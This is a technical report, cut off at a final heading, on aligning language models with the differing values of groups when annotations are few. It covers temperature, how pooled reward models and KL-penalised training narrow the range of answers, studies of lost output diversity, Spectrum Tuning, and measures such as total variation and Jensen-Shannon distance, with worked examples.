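# Matching language models to the values of different groups with few annotations: decoding, steering and their limits

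## What it means for a model to reflect many people's values

A large language model is a program that continues text. To turn one into a chat assistant, a company has to decide what counts as a good answer. That is easy for a date or a sum, but not for a question like "Should shops stay closed on Sundays?", on which people who know all the same facts still disagree. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, pointed out that most work in the field implicitly assumes a single set of intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment drops that assumption and aims for a model that reflects the range of values people hold, rather than the one averaged preference that ordinary training aims at.

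A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and software uses them to pick one. Whether the model reflects many people's values therefore depends partly on those probabilities.

### From scores to a distribution over answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

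A setting called temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax. With z for a logit, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all tokens j.

A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between them, which concentrates probability on the most likely token, while higher temperatures flatten the distribution. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in their lecture notes *Text Generation* that very peaked distributions produce repetitive text and very flat ones produce incoherent text.

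A researcher can put a survey question to a model with a prompt that gives the statement "Shops should stay closed on Sundays", lists three options (1 agree, 2 neutral, 3 disagree) and ends with "Answer:". The next token should be 1, 2 or 3. The researcher can take the probabilities of only those three tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. If their logits are 2, 1 and 0, the rescaled probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67 for "agree", 0.24 for "neutral" and 0.09 for "disagree". The model therefore gives a distribution over the options, even though a user who asks once sees only one of them. A survey of people yields a distribution over the same options, so the researcher can compare the two.

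The comparison also depends on temperature. In this example, the share of "agree" rises to 0.87 and that of "disagree" falls to 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, while at 2 they are 0.51 and 0.19. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the model still favours the same answer, but the measured share of each answer holds only for the temperature used.

### From text predictor to assistant

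A base model is trained only to predict text. Its developers take an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues any document in the manner of that document. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the privileges of farmers under plant breeders' rights.

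Instruction tuning trains a model to answer prompts. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions often appear in lists. To change this, developers collect prompts, each paired with one good response to imitate, and continue the same next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

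A reward model is a stand-in for human judges. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new output layer, to give every response a single number, so that the responses people picked score higher than those they rejected. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j depends only on the difference between their scores r:

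P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. The formula doesn't include the judge's identity, so everyone's choices determine the same score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses that score as a training target. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimising hard against an approximation gives bad results. The broader term, preference training, also covers methods such as direct preference optimization,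 which learn from the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert describes preference training as one of several stages in current practice, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and as the stage that shapes style and the preferences people find hard to put into rules. It also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives.

### One question, three pluralistic answers

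Suppose pollsters put the Sunday statement to two groups of equal size and get the following shares. The figures are invented.

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three definitions of what it means for a model to reflect these people, and each leads to a quite different output on this question.

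Overton pluralism requires one response to set out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may impose further limits, for example for safety. On the Sunday question, the model would explain why some people want shops closed (staff get a day off with their families), why others want them open (people who work all week need time to shop), and why a fair number do not mind either way. It need not give percentages. This approach suits requests for advice, where a single confident opinion might sway the person asking. However, it requires a long answer, and somebody has to decide which views to include. If the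 range is too wide, the response gives a fringe position the same weight as a well-supported one.

Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer faithfully from a named perspective. In the notation of Sorensen and colleagues, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response has to be consistent with a. A model told to answer as a member of group A should reply "agree" and give reasons that people in group A would recognise. An ethical theory may give a single answer to a question, but the members of a group usually don't, and three in ten members of group A did not choose "agree". A model that portrays every member of A as a firm supporter of closed Sundays follows the instruction but hides the disagreement within the group.

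Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give each response to a prompt as the population is. Over a thousand runs of the Sunday question, it would agree about 375 times, disagree about 375 times and stay neutral about 250 times, though any single answer could be entirely one-sided. Researchers call the degree of match distributional alignment. It matters most to people who use models to simulate a population or to test a questionnaire before fielding it. It would suit a customer-service assistant poorly, because the reply would change by chance from one customer to the next. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that matches a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion.

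The definitions can conflict. People who answer a survey rarely lay out both sides first, so a model that matches how they answer will usually fail as an Overton model. Calling a system "pluralistic" is therefore too vague unless its developers say which definition they mean.

### Whose answers count

A complete target must also specify whose judgements decide whether the model has succeeded. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the literature up to October 2026, calls these people the human reference and separates them from the objective (Overton, steerable or distributional). The reference may be a whole population, a country or region compared with others, or a subgroup defined by age, religion or some other attribute. In the table above, "match the public" (bottom row) and "match group A" (top row) are different tasks, although both rows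 come from the same poll.

A model can match the whole population (the bottom row) and still be wrong about both groups (the other two rows). For example, it might give B's distribution when the prompt names A, and A's when it names B. The average of the two is 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, which matches the whole population exactly, but for each group 65 per cent of the probability is on the wrong option. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar invented example, which they present as a mathematical possibility rather than something they observed in a real model. That possibility is reason enough to ask for results for each group.

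But splitting a national sample by age, then gender, then religion soon leaves only a few respondents in each group. A model can then match apparent differences between groups that are only sampling noise.

Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 met their requirement of stating both halves of the target, an objective and a human reference backed by real data. Some of these works pursue several targets, so the 29 works have 38 targets in total. The most common, with ten entries, was matching the answer frequencies of countries or regions. They found no work that tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

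### Why annotations are scarce

Most methods that could meet such targets need human data, and this report focuses on settings where there is little of it. "Low-resource" here means few human annotations, from a handful to some hundreds, whereas the term more commonly refers to languages in which little text exists.

Annotations are scarce partly because they are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts. A developer who wanted a separate reward model for each of twenty groups would have to pay for a similar amount of data twenty times. Judgements from another AI model cost less than a cent each, but the model's guesses about a group's views would still need to be checked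 against judgements from that group.

Expert time is even more expensive. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, have in mind law, medicine and finance, where competent people disagree. A lawyer cannot comment on every post that a moderation system will process, so the authors look for methods that let an expert convey a perspective through a few samples.

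The obstacle to matching public opinion is often a lack of survey data. National surveys cover a fixed list of questions in certain countries and years, so a new question, such as one about a recent technology, has no recorded answers for most populations. Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions, it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist.

What counts as one annotation also varies. It can be a label, such as one person from group A ticking "agree", or a written comment, such as "Agree, because shop staff should have the same day off as their children." Labels are quick to collect and easy to score but give no reasons. A comment takes longer to write, but a developer can put it into a prompt, where it may inform answers to related questions about night shifts or public holidays. Luo and colleagues distinguish coarse comments, which give a general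 guideline ("detect harmful statements"), from granular comments about a particular case ("this is targeting a population of people"), which are more concrete and often cost more to obtain.

Or the annotation can be a measured answer distribution, like the row 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 for group A. This is the only one of the three that shows how common each answer is, so it is the natural one to use for measuring distributional pluralism. Each such annotation is a small survey, and its precision depends on how many people answer. If the true share of "agree" in group A is 0.70, a poll of 50 randomly chosen members will give a share between about 0.57 and 0.83 in nineteen polls out of twenty. With 1,000 respondents, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.73. "Fifty annotations" can thus mean fifty boxes that one person ticks in an afternoon, or fifty questions that a polling firm has put to a thousand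 people each.

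## How training for one best answer narrows what a model says

Luo and colleagues argue for a different approach because conventional training treats every query as having one optimal answer. Where people's preferences diverge sharply, they say, such training produces generic responses that fully satisfy nobody.

The mathematics of preference training supports much of this, but it also shows two separate problems. Developers first pool many people's judgements into one score. They then train the model to maximise that score, which can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Fixing either problem does little to fix the other.

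### Many judges, one score

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. X and Y are firm, opposing positions, and Z is a cautious answer in between. Forty-five per cent of the annotators rank them X, Z, Y, and another 45 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. The remaining 10 per cent put Z first and split evenly over whether X or Y comes next.

Z beats X with 55 per cent of the votes, which come from the Y camp, who all rank X last, and the 10 per cent of annotators who like Z best. Z beats Y by the same margin, and X and Y tie.

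Turned around, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward that a vote implies:

r(i) − r(j) = ln( P(i preferred to j) / P(j preferred to i) ).

Z's lead over X is therefore ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Its lead over Y is the same, and X and Y are level. Rewards of 0.20 for Z and 0 for the other two reproduce all three vote shares, so a reward model with enough data will learn them. The model makes no error, yet it gives the highest score to the answer that only one annotator in ten wants most. You also cannot tell from the three rewards that the annotators form two opposed camps, because a population of nearly indifferent people who all leaned slightly towards Z would have produced the same rewards.

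Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. Z ranks first here because annotators prefer it to the alternatives 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.5 per cent each for X and Y.

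This rule counts people without weighing how much each has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students lose far more than the majority gains. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because a false ranking can move the learned reward in their favour.

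*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fix this. It added an encoder, a network that uses a few comparisons by one user to infer a set of numbers, z, describing that user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so r(i) becomes r(i, z) and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to one user at a time. The only new requirement is several comparisons from the same person, which most annotation projects could record. On language tasks where users disagreed, the method predicted preferences 10 to 25 per cent better than existing approaches. In simulated robot tasks, policies trained on the pooled reward failed by the standards of every group of users.

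Luo and colleagues cite this work for their point about generic responses, but its main text example shows something slightly different. Some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones, and the pooled reward model rates the two equally rather than favouring a bland compromise. Pooling favours a generic answer only when the candidates include one, like Z, that most people find acceptable.

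### From a small lead to most of the output

A lead of 0.20 is slight, and the next stage of training magnifies it. Developers adjust the model so that its answer probabilities π(y) maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), with both sums over all answers y.

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalizes moving away from the starting model (the reference model). The weight of this penalty is β.

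To find the best π, differentiate J with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / C,

where C is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same solution appears in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which also draws the reassuring corollary that no answer available to the reference model ever falls to exactly zero. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum.

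An answer's probability can still get very close to zero. Suppose the reference model gives X, Y and Z equal probability, and β is 0.1. Dividing by β turns Z's lead of 0.20 into 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4. Z is then about 7.4 times as likely as X or Y, and makes up 79 per cent of outputs.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' first choices | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
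| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Separate reward for each camp, answers mixed by camp size | 45% | 45% | 10% |

*Shares of output for the three-answer example with a uniform reference model. Rounding makes the third row sum to 101.*

An example with only two answers shows the effect of sharpening alone. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first answer and 40 per cent the second, the first answer's lead is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, becoming about 58 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time. In the college example, if four customers in five reject the passage on the Pell Grant, it appears in about one response in a million at β = 0.1.

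This is the temperature formula from the previous section, with β in place of T. Here, though, the sharpening is in the model's weights, so it remains even when a user samples at temperature 1.

The last row of the table shows the effect of using a separate reward for each camp. Everyone in the X camp puts X first, so within that camp X's lead is unlimited and the model answers X whatever β is. Mixing the camps' answers in proportion to camp size restores the original shares. Raising β to 1 with a pooled reward doesn't, because Z still gets the largest share. But separate rewards don't prevent sharpening within a group whose members disagree. If a group split 70 to 30 between two answers, the model at β = 0.1 would give the majority's answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

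*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of sharpening. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two answers and training has no KL penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time. Even with the penalty, the trained model reproduces the reward model's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model is uniform, and no real language model is uniform. For example, if 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first answer, β is 1 and the reference model gives that answer 20 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it only 27 per cent of the time, so the minority's answer dominates. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model often put nearly all the probability on one response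 of a pair where the reward model was much closer to undecided. They suspect this is partly due to length, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The optimum then depends only on the rewards. Because that objective alone doesn't yield natural text, they applied the bonus only to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. The gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. More than half of the gap remained in both cases. The method also optimises for the pooled reward, so Z would keep its 38 per cent.

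All of these figures assume perfect training, and real training can give worse results. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. A real network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, and when β is small, the optimiser drifts towards policies that concentrate on fewer and fewer valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the first half of the objective, maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

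But the formula can also return a varied distribution if the reward is designed to produce one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a target that has two separate peaks. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often, and the optimum then matches the target exactly. So reinforcement learning can preserve disagreement, but a score fitted to pooled votes doesn't record how common each first choice was.

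### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested whether this narrowing occurs in practice by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew on over 40 sources to build Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks in which answers legitimately vary. Some tasks contain one person's survey answers or series of judgements, while others contain interchangeable items, such as poems, or draws from a random process.

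One set of tests measured in-context steerability by giving a model a task description and some of a person's earlier answers, then having it predict the next one. On questions with a fixed set of options, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved guessing which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuning optimises. On eight ordinary capability tests in the same format, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples in a prompt, but they did so less well when the examples described a particular person.

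Tuning changed Gemma's probabilities far more than its accuracy. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, its top guess was right 42.1 per cent of the time before tuning and 40.4 per cent after. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability fell from about 22 per cent to under 2 per cent. The tuned model gave almost no probability to answers other than its top guess.

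Tuning also made Gemma and Qwen less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model that puts 70 per cent on each of a hundred predictions should get about seventy of them right. On the same survey, Gemma's average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points before tuning to 22.3 after. Tuning widened the gap in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's tuned version had the smaller gap on four of five datasets.

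To test coverage, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program can check, then sampled 100 answers to each task from each model. When given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen produced an average of five or six different valid answers, while Llama produced 24.

They also measured distributional alignment on seven datasets, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys, instruction tuning raised the divergence from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing balls from an urn.

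*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) later found the same concentration in an even simpler setting. When the correct behaviour was to choose evenly among options, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option.

These comparisons show that the finished assistants are narrower. They don't isolate the cause, because the official releases had gone through several kinds of training, not only preference training. Two possible causes, according to Sorensen and colleagues, are the reward objective and the large share of training tasks with a single right answer.

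### Where in training the variety goes

The developers of the open model family Olmo 3 release a copy of the model after each training stage, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could examine the stages separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. Two versions of the model went through the same stages on different data, first imitating example responses, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

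| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Imitation | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

*Averages over 15 tasks, from Karouzos and colleagues.*

Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate examples, before it was trained on any comparisons between responses. This is evidence against blaming preference training alone. The 2.3 million examples came from only two other models, and next-token training on them taught Think to write like those two. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and was trained further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety.

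Another surprise is that average variety changed little in the reinforcement learning stage, even though it used no KL penalty (β = 0), the setting where sharpening should be worst. A plausible reason is that a correctness check gives all correct answers the same reward, so there is no difference between them for training to amplify. Even so, the stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety for Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where one solution method dominates.

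*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on other models, in which imitation preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it. After preference optimization, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness. The stage of training at which variety is lost seems to depend on the data and the model.

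On questions about values, Olmo Think lost 78 per cent of its variety. The questions came from PRISM, a dataset Karouzos and colleagues use to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who judged the model's range only by its wording would conclude that it had grown.

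Annotators' preferences also contribute to the narrowing. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise research by Zhang and colleagues on typicality bias, the tendency of people to prefer responses to which a base model already gives high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the reward includes a bonus of α times ln π_ref(y), the formula for the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 make the power 3, and the more familiar answer rises to 77 per cent. Separate rewards for each user wouldn't help, because the annotators share this preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of data as well as algorithms.

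Shared tastes and shared training text may also explain why different companies' models resemble one another. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models from three families on a task that rewards unrelated words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most frequent words in all three families. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from several makers tend to choose "Maybe" when offered "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", which closely resembles answer Z. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. Because models resemble one another, querying several vendors' models is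 a poor substitute for asking different kinds of people in pluralistic alignment.

### When fewer answers are better

Some of the variety a model loses in training is just wrong answers. If a base model gives five different answers to a sum, at least four are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of errors from narrowing among correct outputs, and found that the proportions depended heavily on the task. Narrowing among correct outputs made up 38 per cent of the fall in variety on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, both finished Olmo models produced formulaic plots but still beat the base model in over 97 per cent of pairwise comparisons. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with checkable rewards, also cautions that more kinds of valid solution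 are not better in themselves, because some may be risky or expensive.

Answer Z can also be defended. It wins every head-to-head vote, and it is a reasonable choice for somebody who must give a single reply to a divided audience. But a 79 per cent share for Z fails the standard of distributional pluralism, which requires 10 per cent. The model also fails steerable pluralism if it still gives Z when the prompt names the X camp. An organisation that only wants an inoffensive reply may still be happy with this result.

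Developers cannot solve this problem by going back to the base model. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, concludes that base models match distributions better but are less usable because they follow instructions poorly. The coverage tests in *Spectrum Tuning* support this conclusion. When the base models were given a description and no examples, fewer than 20 per cent of their outputs were valid. They scored well on survey distributions, but Sorensen and colleagues computed those scores after rescaling the probabilities of the valid options to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the base models had put only about half of their probability on valid options.

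### Training that rewards a match

Training doesn't inherently push a model towards one answer. Next-token training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to each observed answer. If 60 per cent of people in the data say "agree" and 40 per cent "disagree", a model that gives "agree" a probability of 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 98 per cent has a loss of 1.58, because every "disagree" adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the population. Skobelev and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on enough survey answers brings the variety of a model's answers close to the human level. They also found that some models start out too varied for their task rather than too narrow.

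Training a model to imitate example responses also uses cross-entropy loss, which makes the Olmo results less surprising. Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the distribution of responses in the data, so if the data contain only one polished response per prompt, the model learns to favor a single response.

Spectrum Tuning, the title method of the paper by Sorensen and colleagues, applies the same loss to different data. Each training text opens with a description of a task, such as naming a random country in Asia, and continues with many answers in shuffled order. The loss covers only the answers. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it minimizes the loss by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit, in the right proportions. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer which person or process produced them. The researchers left the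 description out of a fifth of the texts so that the model had to rely on the example answers. They trained base models for one pass through 38,800 such texts and tested them on datasets from other sources.

| Average over three models | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from target distributions (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
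| Different valid answers in 100, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

*Results from Sorensen and colleagues.*

The largest gain is in the middle row, where the base models lack examples of valid answers. On distributional alignment, Spectrum Tuning improved modestly on the base models, coming closer to the target in 10 of 21 comparisons, tying in 10 and doing worse in 1. The share of probability on valid options changed more, rising to over 90 per cent.

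When the researchers started from the instruction-tuned weights instead, the average divergence was again 0.069, so instruction tuning had not destroyed the information needed to match a population. When they trained base models on 3,900 texts in the same format but with single-answer tasks, divergence rose to 0.111, which was worse than with no further training, while the same number of texts from Spectrum Suite gave 0.086.

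Spectrum-tuned models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on general capability tests and often ignore instructions such as "in five words". They attempt whatever the description asks for, with no safeguards against harmful requests. Human judges rated open-ended chat responses for Gemma only, and the clear gain over the base model appeared on only one of the two sets of prompts. All three models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The 38,800 texts are far beyond a low-resource budget, but a developer needs to pay for them only once, since the benefits carried over to populations and questions not in the training data.

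## Measuring how close a model's answers are to a group's

To test whether a method brings a model closer to a group, researchers need a record of the group's answers and a measure of how far the model's answers are from them. Most of these records come from three collections of survey data. The choice of measure matters because a model with no information about the group can score well on some common ones.

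### The surveys used as targets

OpinionQA, introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life. They come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people in the United States recruited from randomly chosen addresses. Each group is everyone who gave the same answer to a background question, such as people aged 65 or over, Republicans, Hindus or the widowed. There are 60 groups and they overlap, so a widowed Republican of 70 belongs to at least three. A model tested against "Muslims" on OpinionQA is being compared with Muslims in the United States who joined the Pew panel.

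In GlobalOpinionQA, the groups are countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built the dataset from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey (*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, 2023). They combined each country's responses into one distribution, which they acknowledge hides the variety of opinion within the country. Pew doesn't ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

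Other researchers use the World Values Survey directly, since its standard questionnaire makes countries easier to compare. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses the survey's latest wave, which covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The paper excludes questions that call for personal experience or have an objective answer, leaving 144.

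### Four measures on one question

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses the example of a Pew question about how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority", 34.0 per cent "important, but not a top priority", 8.2 per cent "a lower priority" and 3.9 per cent "should not be done".

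Three imaginary models serve as examples. The always-top model answers "a top priority" every time. The uniform model gives each option 25 per cent. The swapped model matches the group's shares except that it exchanges the two largest, giving 34.0 per cent to "a top priority" and 53.8 per cent to "important".

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

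TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|.

The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is closer. For the always-top model, which puts all its probability on the group's most common answer, it is ½ (0.462 + 0.340 + 0.082 + 0.039), or 0.46. For the uniform model, which gives all four options equal probability, it is ½ (0.288 + 0.090 + 0.168 + 0.211), or 0.38. The uniform model scores better even though it would give the same answer to any question with four options, while the always-top model is right about what most people think.

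Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two, m(i) = ½ (p(i) + q(i)):

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ p(i) log₂( p(i)/m(i) ) + ½ Σ q(i) log₂( q(i)/m(i) ) ).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance also runs from 0 to 1. The always-top model has a distance of 0.53 and the uniform model 0.37. Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus this distance, so that higher is better. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Sorensen and colleagues used to test Spectrum Tuning, is the same quantity before taking the square root. It is only 0.28 for the always-top model, so confusing the two can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

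Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question on which everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" both have a total variation of 1, though the first is much closer to the truth. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each bit of probability by the number of steps it has to move along the scale. Dividing by the longest possible move and subtracting from 1 gives their alignment score. For N options in order,

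A(P, Q) = 1 − Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)| / (N − 1),

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or earlier. To turn the real answers into those of the always-top model, 0.340 has to move one step, 0.082 two steps and 0.039 three steps, which comes to 0.62. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.79. The uniform model scores only 0.71, because it puts a quarter of its answers on "should not be done", three steps away from the most popular option. So this measure reverses the ranking.

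If 45 per cent of people chose each end of a four-point scale and 5 per cent chose each middle option, a model that spread its answers evenly across the four options would score 0.87, and a model that always chose the same end would score 0.50.

A majority-answer score ignores the shares and asks whether the model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one. Over many questions, researchers can summarise this with F1. For each option, precision is the proportion of the model's choices of that option that are correct, and recall is the proportion of the questions won by that option on which the model chose it. F1 combines them:

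F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Averaging F1 over the options penalises a model that always gives the same answer. If "agree" is the group's most common answer to 80 questions out of 100 and "disagree" to the other 20, a model that always agrees is right 80 per cent of the time. But its F1 is 0.89 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", an average of 0.44. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses a version that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

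| | Total variation (lower is better) | Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) | Alignment score (higher is better) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-top model | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.79 | Right |
| Uniform model | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.71 | No favourite |
| Swapped model | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.93 | Wrong |

*Three imaginary models on the Pew question about education spending.*

The swapped model does best on all three distances but is still wrong about what most people want. This error may not matter for estimating roughly how divided the public is, but it matters a lot for predicting which option would win.

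### Scores measured from the uniform baseline

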